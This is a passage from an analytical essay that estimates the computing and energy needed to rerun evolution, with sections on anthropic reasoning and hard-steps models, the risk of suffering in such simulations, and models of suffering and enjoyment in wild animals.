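One operation per atom per second is far too few, as the post admits. Molecular simulations typically advance by about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) at a time, so a real atom-by-atom simulation would need at least 10^75 FLOP. But the inside of a rock hardly changes from one century to the next, so a program could skip nearly all of it. The argument about DNA is sound, but it shows only that bodies and surroundings matter to evolution, not that the position of each atom does.

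### Estimating from the energy the Earth receives

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the researcher Ege Erdil tried to set an upper limit on evolution's computing without deciding what to simulate. He starts from the fact that computing takes energy and that the Earth has had a limited amount of it.

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed a minimum energy for erasing a bit, now called Landauer's limit. Erasing leaves the bit in the same state whether it was 0 or 1 before, and the machine must release heat when it loses that information. The minimum energy is kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, explains that Landauer's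 original formula covers only a simple case. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this heat loss altogether.

Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's calculation, which goes as follows:

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. At 3 K, about the temperature of the space into which the Earth radiates, this could pay for 10^47 bit erasures a year.
3. The Earth's surface is actually at about 300 K, where each erasure costs a hundred times more. That leaves 10^45.
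4. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which leaves 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP.
5. Physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than Landauer's limit, which leaves 10^37 to 10^39.
6. Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the Earth's energy goes into evolution, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year.
7. Over a billion years, the total is 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

Erdil settled on 10^45. One of his deductions agrees well with Alan Winfield's independent estimate, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, that photosynthesis captures 3 × 10^21 joules a year, about one part in 1,300 of Erdil's budget. The deduction for inefficiency is more open to dispute. A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* argued that applying Landauer's limit to switches alone ignores the energy lost in wiring, which dominates in both brains and chips. Erdil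 replied that he had already allowed about five orders of magnitude for this.

### Whether human efficiency gives an upper bound

Ahuja and Schmidt thought Landauer's limit was too generous, and replaced it with the efficiency of a human being. They divided the energy a person uses by the computing the person's brain does to get joules per FLOP, then applied that figure to the Earth's energy. This gave at most 1.7 × 10^40 FLOP using the energy of the whole body, and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's energy alone. They rounded the lower figure to 2 × 10^40 and proposed it as a new upper bound, a fifth of Cotra's estimate. They reasoned that the average joule reaching the Earth surely does less computing than the average joule in a person, since much of the incoming energy just warms the air or is reflected back into space.

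That premise is reasonable, but it doesn't lead to 2 × 10^40 FLOP. A person uses about 100 watts, according to the Santa Fe Institute. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Cotra assumes, that is 10^13 FLOP per joule used by the whole body. A billion years of the Earth's energy is 4 × 10^33 joules, so the bound should be 4 × 10^46 FLOP. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet behind the revision, divides energy by the energy needed per FLOP, so getting 2 × 10^40 requires either much less energy or a much less capable brain.

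One way to get close is to count only the energy that photosynthesis captures and assume that a human brain performs 10^12 FLOP/s, which gives about 3 × 10^40 FLOP. But 10^12 is the lowest brain estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt quote, and the highest is more than nine orders of magnitude greater. An upper bound has to use a high value for anything so uncertain. Even Cotra's mid-range 10^15 FLOP/s raises the total to 3 × 10^43 FLOP, which is 300 times her own estimate.

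The human brain also may not set a ceiling for the rest of life, because cells compute too, in the sense that they read genes and use them to assemble proteins. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (2017) found that the efficiency of this work depends strongly on a cell's size and architecture.

The larger problem, which Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, is that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A bound on what evolution computed would then not limit what a rerun would require. Winfield gives an example from evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed control programs for simulated robots. A typical experiment might test 100 robots in each of 1,000 generations, with controllers of about 100 artificial neurons, and use 9 million joules over ten hours on a desktop computer. He concludes that each robot uses 9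 joules an hour, about 2,000 times as much as a living creature weighing one milligram.

The gap is probably larger. The experiment has 100,000 robots, so each one uses 90 joules. Winfield spreads those joules over the full ten hours, but each robot exists for only one generation, which lasts 36 seconds. If the computer runs a whole generation at once, each robot uses energy at 9,000 joules an hour, about two million times the rate of the living creature.

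Winfield also tried to estimate how much energy it took to evolve humans. Photosynthesis has captured a total of 5.7 × 10^30 joules. For a lower bound, he counted only the populations in the direct human line and reported 8 × 10^21 joules. (The entries in his table multiply to a tenth of that, which is slightly more energy than the world now uses in a year.) The true figure depends on how much other life was needed to produce humans, which Winfield thinks we cannot know.

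The table below brings the estimates together. Entries marked "extra" cover only the surroundings, and would come on top of the 10^41 for brains.

| Estimate | Main assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's count of brains | 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each | 10^41 |
| Video-game surroundings | One Minecraft computer serves the whole planet | 5 × 10^27 extra |
| Weather | One early climate computer runs throughout | 4 × 10^29 extra |
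| Ten-metre squares | About 10^12 FLOP/s for each square | 4 × 10^40 extra |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's energy estimate | Life computes no more efficiently than a human body | 2 × 10^40 |
| Erdil's energy estimate | Landauer's limit, less about nine orders of magnitude for waste and other uses | 10^45 |
| A graphics card per worm | 10^11 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings | 10^48 |
| Every atom | One operation per atom per second | 10^60 |

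If a run treats microbes as densities and simulates only the parts of a worm's surroundings that it can sense, 10^41 FLOP still seems a reasonable round estimate, provided Cotra's allowance for neurons is about right. Erdil's 10^45 FLOP would cover a good deal of extra biology. The atom-by-atom figure mainly illustrates how much a programmer has to leave out.

### Who could pay for a rerun

By Cotra's figures, the world's animals do as much computing in 20 seconds as the largest AI training runs of 2026 did in total. All the world's AI hardware combined would take about 30 billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP, more than twice the age of the universe. This assumes a hundred million chips performing 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 3 × 10^30 FLOP a year in total, which is probably generous.

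Current AI chips perform roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. At that rate, 10^41 FLOP takes 10^29 joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 joules per second, so this is a little over four minutes of its total output. People use about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, and at that rate would take 170 million years to use as much.

| Total FLOP | Energy at 10^12 FLOP per joule | Time for the whole Sun to supply it | Time at humanity's present energy use |
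|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 10^29 joules | 4 minutes | 170 million years |
| 10^45 | 10^33 joules | 30 days | 1.7 trillion years |
| 10^60 | 10^48 joules | 80 trillion years | 2 × 10^27 years |

The atom-by-atom version would use as much energy as about 8,000 stars like the Sun emit over their lifetimes of about ten billion years each.

No company or government could attempt even the least demanding of these with present chips. Building more power stations would not solve the problem, because all the energy that goes into a computer comes out as heat. If computers on the Earth's surface used 10^29 joules over a century, they would release 250 times as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun over that time, so they would have to be in space. Collectors that caught a millionth of the Sun's output, about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, could supply the energy in eight years.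 The same collectors would need about 80,000 years to supply the energy for Erdil's 10^45 FLOP.

With more efficient computers, the energy available on Earth could be enough for the project. At Landauer's limit, and with 1,000 erasures for each FLOP, 10^41 FLOP would take 3 × 10^23 joules. That is about 500 years of humanity's present energy use, or less than a month of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This would require chips more than 300,000 times as energy-efficient as today's.

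Speed is a separate obstacle that extra energy doesn't remove. To fit 600 million years into a century, a simulation has to run six million times faster than life. If it updates each neuron once per simulated millisecond, it has less than 0.2 nanoseconds for each update, about half of one clock cycle on an ordinary processor. Splitting the work among more machines doesn't help, because each update depends on the one before. The commenter who proposed the ten-metre squares conceded that such delays would stretch a run to dozens of years at least. On processors like today's, a run would take more like thousands of years.

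A full rerun would therefore require either a civilisation that already collects energy across its solar system and is willing to wait a very long time, or one still on its home planet with computers close to the limits of physics. On these numbers, Tomasik was right that the danger of simulated evolution comes from a future civilisation rather than any present laboratory.

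## How many planets would have to be simulated

The cost estimates so far are for evolution on a single planet. Evolution produced human intelligence on Earth, but we would have seen that success whatever the odds against it. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners will hear that every ticket won, whether one ticket in ten wins or one in ten million. A researcher therefore can't conclude from Earth's history that simulating one planet would be enough.

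Shulman and Bostrom use "Hard Intelligence" for their one-in-10^1000 case and "Non-hard Intelligence" for the case in which most planets with life evolve intelligence. If Hard Intelligence is true, a rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, even if it were repeated as many times as any physically possible computer could manage.

Most traits don't raise this difficulty. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it in bats suggests that it is fairly easy. Creatures don't need sonar to ask how hard it is to evolve, but only intelligent creatures can ask that about intelligence, and they will always find at least one example.

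### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence here. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should think of themselves as picked at random from a wider group of observers, called their reference class, which might be "humans" or "intelligent beings". Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also, other things equal, treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

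Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, you know the rules, and you find that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

With SSA alone, you start at even odds, because everyone is in a room without knowing its number whether the coin lands heads or tails. Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. After heads, everyone would be in those rooms, but after tails only 1% would be. Your discovery is therefore 100 times as likely after heads, so the chance of heads rises to 100/101.

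With SIA as well, you start by favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning the room number favours heads by 100 to 1, so the two factors cancel and you end at even odds.

| Rule | Chance of heads before you learn your room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The reasoning in the coin example also applies to the difficulty of evolving intelligence. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, our existence is uninformative under SSA, because all such beings live on planets where intelligence evolved. Finding sonar on Earth is still informative. Someone who had thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers have sonar should then consider the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

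Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), our existence is almost conclusive evidence against Hard Intelligence. Non-hard Intelligence would produce 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds relative to Hard Intelligence by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

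Many people find it suspicious that SIA could settle a biological question with almost no biology. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Ege Erdil, whose energy estimate is discussed earlier, doesn't think SIA can be justified.

Even under SIA, the first rerun might not produce intelligence. Intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we see no aliens. If it evolved quickly and almost everywhere, there might be fewer observers in our situation, because most civilisations would be older or have neighbours. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, so thousands of runs could still be needed.

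### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Anyone who rejects SIA has to look for evidence that the selection effect can't explain. Human observers are bound to find that intelligence, and everything it requires, evolved once among their own ancestors. Independent cases of something similar evolving are informative because the selection effect doesn't guarantee them.

Several animal lineages evolved intelligence separately from ours. Octopuses, which Moravec had already cited, use tools and have good memories. Crows and elephants are more closely related to us; their lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants also use tools, and can recognise their own reflections in the mirror test. Since clever animals evolved repeatedly from a wormlike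 ancestor, this evidently did not require extraordinary luck.

All these animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. Their intelligence could also depend on some less visible feature that the ancestor had by luck. All animals with eyes, for example, use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had, even though eyes look like a clear case of repeated evolution.

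In a rerun that begins with worms, this kind of luck would matter only if the programmers failed to copy the lucky feature. They might well fail, because nobody has a specimen of the ancestor and they would not know which feature to copy.

The other gap is between crows and humans. Crow or octopus brains may work in a way that doesn't scale up to human intelligence, just as chess programs beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. No other species has reached a human level. This is only weak evidence that reaching it is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, and humans have outlived every other hominid. But a rerun would still have to close this gap, and we can infer little from the convergent cases about how often it would succeed.

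### Hard steps and the timing of evolution

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983) argued from timing that intelligence is rare. Humans took between four and five billion years to evolve, and the Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion. It is odd that these figures are so close, because biology and the physics of stars seem unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have found ourselves on a young Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it never evolves on nearly all planets, and on the few where it does, it has to evolve before the star dies, often late in the star's life. Carter thought the second explanation much more likely.

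The physicist Brandon Carter supposed that the path to intelligence includes a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. In an analogy that Shulman and Bostrom quote, the economist Robin Hanson compares this to a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five in time. In Hanson's example of a success, the three longest times are 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, although the three hardest locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among people who succeed, even a lock that takes a million years on average would have taken only 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

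Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through a planet's history, with a similar interval between the last step and the deadline. Their timing shows roughly how many there were, but not how hard any of them was. The number of runs needed depends on that difficulty, so it can't be worked out from the timing alone.

With *n* hard steps, the last comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Carter at first proposed one or two steps, because he took the habitable period to be the Sun's full ten billion years. Later estimates give the Earth only about another 1.1 billion habitable years, so humans arrived four-fifths of the way through, which fits four steps best. Carter considered a higher count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence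 as early as the Earth did. The same formula gives about 1% for twenty steps.

Biologists had mostly left the hard-steps argument to physicists and economists. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues asked whether there were any hard steps. The popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells (eukaryotes), animals and *Homo sapiens*. People think these steps were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

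They give three other explanations for why an innovation might seem to have evolved only once. It may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out without a trace. For instance, a group of amoebas acquired photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, and biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice. An innovation may also fill its niche so completely that later versions can't get started. Or it may destroy the conditions that produced it, as photosynthesis did when it filled the air with oxygen and ended the chemistry in which life began.

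On this view, humans arrived late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them, and luck played little part. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's argument and don't claim to have refuted it. If they are right, a programmer could start with worms in well-oxygenated water and have a decent chance of succeeding in a single run.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts part of this but keeps hard steps in his model. Oxygen took about half a billion years to build up after photosynthesis began to release it, and eukaryotes took at least a billion years to transform the planet. After allowing 1.5 billion years for such delays, Watson finds that two or three hard steps fit better than four. His candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and the emergence of humans.

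The last of these matters most for a rerun. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil argues that apes became humans too quickly for this to have been a hard step, and the timing is some evidence for his view. With five hard steps, the chance that a given one took six million years or less, about the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, is about 0.5%.

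But Erdil's argument assumes the wait began with apes. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. If some early fish or reptile lineage could have taken the step, the wait began with those animals, and 500 million years is an ordinary interval for a hard step. The argument is therefore good against a hard step that only apes could take, but much weaker against one that many animals could have taken but didn't.

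### How much computation luck could add

The crude way to allow for luck is to multiply the compute needed for one run by the number of planets it takes to get one success. Erdil took that number from Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, described in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021). Grabby civilisations expand and visibly change the regions they control. Hanson estimates that they begin about a billion light years apart, and Erdil estimates that a region of that size contains about 10^20 planets. Multiplying Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by 10^20 gives 10^61 FLOP.

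A commenter on Erdil's post objected that simulating many planets side by side is much less useful than simulating one planet for longer. Erdil calculated that if intelligence requires *N* hard steps, the chance of completing them all in time *T* grows as *T^N* while it is small. With ten hard steps, running the simulation 100 times as long multiplies the chance of success by 100^10, or 10^20. This would raise odds of one in 10^20 to roughly even, so allowing for luck multiplies the computing needed by only 100. With *N* steps, the same starting odds add about 20/*N* orders of magnitude. A longer run wouldn't work on a real planet because its star ages, but a programmer can keep a simulated sun steady for as long as necessary.

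| Hard steps | Who suggests about this number | Extra computation if one planet in 10^20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carter in 1983 (one or two) | 10^20 times |
| 2 to 3 | Watson | 5 million to 10 billion times |
| 5 to 6 | Carter in 2007 | 2,000 to 10,000 times |
| 10 | Erdil, citing Hanson | 100 times |

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil concluded that the adjustment is probably within six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10^47 FLOP at most. Under Erdil's formula, six orders of magnitude corresponds to slightly more than three hard steps. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* puts the number between about three and nine, so slightly more than three is near the bottom of its range, where luck adds the most computation. With Watson's two or three steps, the adjustment would be larger, at seven to ten orders of magnitude.

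The formula also covers the whole history of life, whereas a rerun that starts with worms has to repeat only the later steps. If just one hard step remains, making the run a million times longer is no better than running a million planets. The chance of that step could be almost anything. Three equally hard steps that together succeed on one planet in 10^20 would each have a chance of about one in five million, but the timing gives no reason to think they were equally hard. The 10^20 figure also depends on a theory about alien civilisations, which nobody has observed. Erdil worried that in an infinite universe the number of failed planets behind our success could be arbitrarily large. Six orders of magnitude seems a fair guess at the contribution of luck, but the true figure could be higher.

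### Failed runs with and without animals

If one run in a million produces human-level intelligence, researchers would need a million runs on average to get one success. They would have a 63% chance of at least one success within the first million runs, and would need about three million runs for a 95% chance.

The number of animals in these runs depends on when the unlikely step occurs. Suppose the step is the origin of eukaryotes, and the researchers start each run with bacteria. Nearly every run then ends with only microbes, which have no neurons. Only the successful run has animals, so the project simulates one history of animal life, just as it would if no luck were involved. The failed runs also need no computing for nervous systems.

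If the unlikely step comes after animals appear, each failed run contains a full history of animal life, spanning hundreds of millions of years. It has worms, then fish and insects, and perhaps creatures as clever as crows, but never anything like a human. A million such runs contain a million times as many animals as one run and take about 10^47 FLOP. On present chips, that would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in eight years. A single run that lasted a million times as long would contain about as many animals.

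The failed runs could well contain more animal life than the successful one. On Earth, about 600 million years passed between the first nervous systems and humans. If researchers let a failing run continue until its planet became uninhabitable, it would have roughly another 1.1 billion years of animals, making its period of animal life nearly three times as long.

Starting with worms saves a great deal of computing, but it also rules out runs that fail harmlessly, before animals evolve. On Watson's account, a run that starts there skips photosynthesis and eukaryotes and has only the step to humans left, so every failed run contains animals. All eight earlier studies that Mills and colleagues surveyed list *Homo sapiens* or something close to it as a hard step, while only one lists animal intelligence. Mills and colleagues reply that tool use, problem-solving and social learning all exist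 in other species, and that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives. The number of histories of animal life to simulate could be one or a million, depending on whether they are right.

Shulman and Bostrom describe another kind of failure that the timing evidence can't detect. Nervous systems might evolve easily but usually in a form that doesn't scale up to human intelligence. The first form to appear would take over the available niches and keep better ones out. These planets would have plenty of animals but would never produce human intelligence, and researchers might not recognise the problem until they had simulated a great many of them.

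The risk of suffering is greatest when success is unlikely but achievable. If one run in ten succeeds, researchers should expect few failures before the first success. If one in 10^1000 does, sensible researchers would eventually give up, although they might simulate many planets first. If one in a million does, a sufficiently rich civilisation might decide to continue until it succeeded.

### Simulating planets to learn about aliens

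In Tomasik's scenario, a superintelligence simulates evolution on many kinds of planet to find out how alien life is distributed. It would have to continue after intelligence first evolved, because planets that produce only fish are also part of that distribution. A civilisation that only wanted intelligence could stop at its first success, and would have easier ways to get it anyway. If intelligence evolved in one run in a million, measuring that rate to within about 10% would take about 100 successes, and so about 100 million runs for each kind of planet. Tomasik adds that scientists might run even more simulations of organisms that never existed, to explore what kinds of minds are possible.

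Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives a practical reason to do this. S-risks are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, and the guide calls them incidental when the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other aim. Its examples include detailed simulations of evolution. A civilisation expanding through space might run them to predict what other civilisations are like and avoid harmful encounters with them. It might leave the suffering in because removing it would take effort or make the simulations less accurate.

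This scenario is very speculative, and it is hard to give it a useful probability. It requires a civilisation with enormous computing power, simulated animals that can feel, a decision to simulate them in detail, and nobody willing or able to prevent their suffering. It doesn't require anyone to be cruel, though, because curiosity about aliens is an ordinary motive. There is no direct evidence that any of this will happen, and according to the guide, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

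Simulated animals are also probably unnecessary for answering the question about aliens. The model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* uses three numbers: how fast civilisations expand, how often they appear, and a power that represents the number of hard steps. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* builds on it and compares the results under SSA, SIA and an approach based on decision theory. Both models estimate how civilisations are spread through space and time without including any organisms.

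Such models are weak because they rely on the history of one planet, which we know about only because evolution succeeded there. Simulating planets would avoid this problem, since researchers would see the failures too. Telescopes could supply some of the same information much more cheaply. Watson suggests looking for planets whose air contains both oxygen and gases such as methane, which together would be strong evidence of photosynthesis. If such planets are common, the early steps were probably not hard, while finding none would make hard steps more plausible.

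A civilisation could learn much less from telescopes about whether animals on those planets usually become intelligent, and almost nothing from statistical models about what aliens want or how they would behave in a conflict. It would have little reason to simulate animals in detail if it only wanted to know how common its neighbours were, but it might have a much better reason if it needed to predict how they would think.

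## Suffering and enjoyment in wild animal populations

Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not those traits make the animals' lives better. A faithful rerun of evolution would therefore probably reproduce a lot of suffering along with intelligence. Writers disagree about whether animals' pleasures outweigh their suffering.

*Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) uses an invented species to show how producing more surviving young can reduce total welfare. Each adult has ten young, of which three survive to breed. A survivor's life is worth +2 units of welfare, and the life of an animal that dies young is worth −1. The total welfare of the ten young is 3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1. If each adult had five young and two survived, the total would be 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1. But the first population trebles every generation while the second doubles, so selection would favour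 the larger broods.

Suffering can also help an animal to reproduce. Ng argues that genes can't specify the best response to every situation, so feelings guide some of the behaviour of flexible animals. An animal that enjoys eating and suffers when it starves will look for food in places its ancestors never saw. A smaller pleasure could in principle replace the suffering, since a starving animal would still have something to gain by eating. But Ng argues that feelings use energy and that each extra unit of pleasure uses more than the last, so rewarding success and punishing failure usually takes less energy than doubling the reward.

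This explains why pain exists, but much pain does the animal no good. Kahane points out in *Was Evolution Worth It?* that the pain of dying usually has no effect on how many offspring an animal leaves, so there is no selection pressure to reduce it. A mechanism that switched pain off at the right moment would have disadvantages, and an animal about to die would not leave more descendants by having it.

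### A million eggs

If each female in a fish population lays a million eggs over her life and the population stays the same size, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed. The other 999,998 die before breeding. If females evolved to lay two million eggs without the population growing or shrinking, an average of two would still survive and another million would die.

Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, sets out the standard equation for this kind of population:

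dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, r is how fast the population grows when it has plenty of room, and K is the largest population the environment can support. When N reaches K, growth stops, and every further birth must be matched by a death. The equation doesn't show which animals die, but in species that produce many young and give them little care, most of those that die are very young.

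Such species are common. Ng cites figures of 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per brood for a bullfrog, 8,500 per spawning for an American lobster and at least 500,000 for an eastern oyster. A starling, by comparison, lays four to six. Horta notes that invertebrates generally produce large numbers of offspring, as do many fish and amphibians, so the wild animals people usually picture, such as adult elephants and tigers, are very unrepresentative.

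### Predators, hunger and parasites

Charles Krebs and colleagues tracked snowshoe hares in Canada's Yukon with radio collars for years and found that predators caused more than 80% of the deaths. Predators also exert selection pressure on the hares' coats, which turn white for winter. In Montana, Marketa Zimova and colleagues found that hares whose coats didn't match the ground were up to 7% less likely to survive each week.

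The best-known case of starvation among wild animals is the 1977 drought on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. Peter Grant, Peter Boag and their colleagues were already measuring the island's medium ground finches. The birds ate the small seeds first, which left mostly large, hard ones, and the population fell by about 85%. The survivors tended to have deeper beaks, which could crack the remaining seeds, and their chicks inherited this trait.

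Parasites, in the broad sense that includes viruses, can select just as strongly. In 1950, Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Frank Fenner and colleagues later infected young wild rabbits with a milder strain. It killed 90% of rabbits from populations with no history of the disease, but only about 25% of those whose ancestors had been through seven years of epidemics. The virus evolved too. Rabbits that lived longer infected more others, so the strains that came to dominate took roughly two to four weeks to kill a rabbit, while the original had taken less than two.

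Hunger arises wherever animals multiply and food is limited, while predators need prey and parasites need hosts. A hare's white coat and watchfulness are useful only because predators exist, and its immune system is useful mainly because parasites do. Without predators, selection would gradually stop maintaining the defences against them, but the hares would not necessarily live well, because removing one cause of death mostly leaves more animals to face the next. When Krebs and colleagues fenced out the hares' mammalian predators, hare density doubled. Extra food alone trebled it, and the two together raised it elevenfold.

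The causes of death also change with age. Predation accounts for almost twice as large a share of deaths among juvenile mammals and reptiles as among adults, according to Hecht's *The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals' welfare* (2021). Crowding can help one age group and harm another. Adult great crested newts survive better in crowded ponds because a predator is less likely to catch any one of them, but their young grow less and die more often because they compete for food.

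### Ng's model and its error

Ng's 1995 paper also contained what looked like a proof that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature, under reasonable assumptions. He called this the Buddhist Premise. The model goes as follows:

1. Every animal either succeeds in breeding or fails. There are *n* failures for each success, and *n* is greater than one.
2. Each success brings an amount of enjoyment, *E*, and each failure an amount of suffering, *S*. Both have a biological cost, such as energy, which Ng writes as C_E and C_S.
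3. The costs have diminishing returns, so each extra unit of cost buys less feeling than the last. In mathematical terms, the functions linking cost to feeling are concave. Ng also assumes that they are the same for enjoyment and suffering.
4. What motivates an animal is the gap between success and failure, *E* + *S*. Selection makes this gap as large as possible for a fixed total cost, C_E + nC_S.

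Suffering uses a lot of resources in this model because *n* animals suffer, while only one feels enjoyment. Resources are best divided when the last unit is equally effective whether it goes to enjoyment or suffering. This requires nE′ = S′, where E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that one more unit of resources would produce in one animal. It follows that the more often animals fail, the less each failure hurts compared with the pleasure of success. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species.

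He then used a diagram to argue that this fairness was only partial. With two failures for every success, for instance, the suffering from each failure would be less than the enjoyment from the success, but the combined suffering from both failures would be greater.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the diagram was misleading. Diminishing returns do not guarantee that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment, because the suffering per failure can fall faster than the number of failures rises. If feeling grows as the cost raised to the power ¾, the condition gives E = n³S, where E is the enjoyment per success, S is the suffering per failure, and n is the number of failures per success. With two failures per success, each success brings 8*S* of enjoyment and the two failures together bring 2*S* of suffering.

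The proof requires the stronger assumption that the square of the function is also concave. Substituting n = S′/E′ into the claim nS > E gives SS′ > EE′. Each side is half the slope of the squared function, at C_S on the left and at C_E on the right. Since C_S is the smaller cost, the claim holds if that slope falls as costs rise.

The table shows the corrected model's results at three possible powers, for a species with two failures per success and for the fish with a million eggs.

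| Feeling grows as cost to the power | Two failures per success | 499,999 failures per success |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Suffering is 1.6 times enjoyment | Suffering is 6,300 times enjoyment |
| ½ | Equal | Equal |
| ¾ | Enjoyment is 4 times suffering | Enjoyment is 250 billion times suffering |

All three functions have diminishing returns, and nobody has measured which is closest to the truth, or even how enjoyment and suffering burden an animal. Groff and Ng suggest they may use up the chemicals that carry signals in the brain, use the energy needed to make those chemicals, or have side effects such as distraction. The model's results vary too much with an unmeasured number to support an opinion about suffering and enjoyment in fish.

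They also tried a logarithmic function, partly because people perceive differences, such as those between the lengths of two lines, on a roughly logarithmic scale. With this function, suffering exceeds enjoyment if each animal has a large budget for feeling, which might mean more intense experience, and enjoyment exceeds suffering if the budget is small.

When failures are common and the budget is small, the logarithmic formula makes the spending on suffering negative, which is impossible. If that spending is set to zero instead, failing animals feel nothing and enjoyment still exceeds suffering, but only because of the few survivors. For the fish with a million eggs, a small budget might give a net enjoyment of 0.00002 units per animal, while a budget six times larger gives a net suffering of about 0.7. So the logarithmic version is less even-handed than it looks, because a very prolific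 species can have a lot of net suffering per animal but hardly any net enjoyment.

Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to predominate, and that other writers should become somewhat less pessimistic. That seems fair for anyone who had relied on the proof they corrected. But the correction doesn't show that suffering and enjoyment balance, or that young animals suffer little when they die.

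### How far selection would tone suffering down

Some readers took the correction as positive evidence that nature is less bad than it looks. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, replies to what he calls the Evening Out Argument. It holds that selection will have made very common, unavoidable suffering less intense, because keeping such frequent suffering intense would take too many resources.

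Gloor thinks this is plausible for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and have little use for learning to protect their legs. Baby sea turtles are different because, although most die young, a survivor may need its flippers for another 50 to 80 years. Only survivors breed, so selection favours whatever capacity for pain helps them, and every hatchling inherits it. A hatchling caught by a bird therefore probably feels no less pain because its odds of survival were poor.

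The argument also fits hunger and fear poorly. The pain of a burn can teach an animal to avoid fire and is then no longer needed, but hunger has to make an animal look for food every day, however often it has been hungry before. An animal that got used to hunger would stop foraging. Fear works similarly in prey animals, which have to stay watchful even when no predator is near.

Pain that an animal can do nothing about is another exception. An animal with worms in its gut may be unable to remove them, and arthritis in old age has little effect on how many offspring an animal leaves. Gloor thinks accidental, lasting bliss is less common, because an animal that was always content would stop doing what it needs to survive, while one in chronic pain can often still breed.

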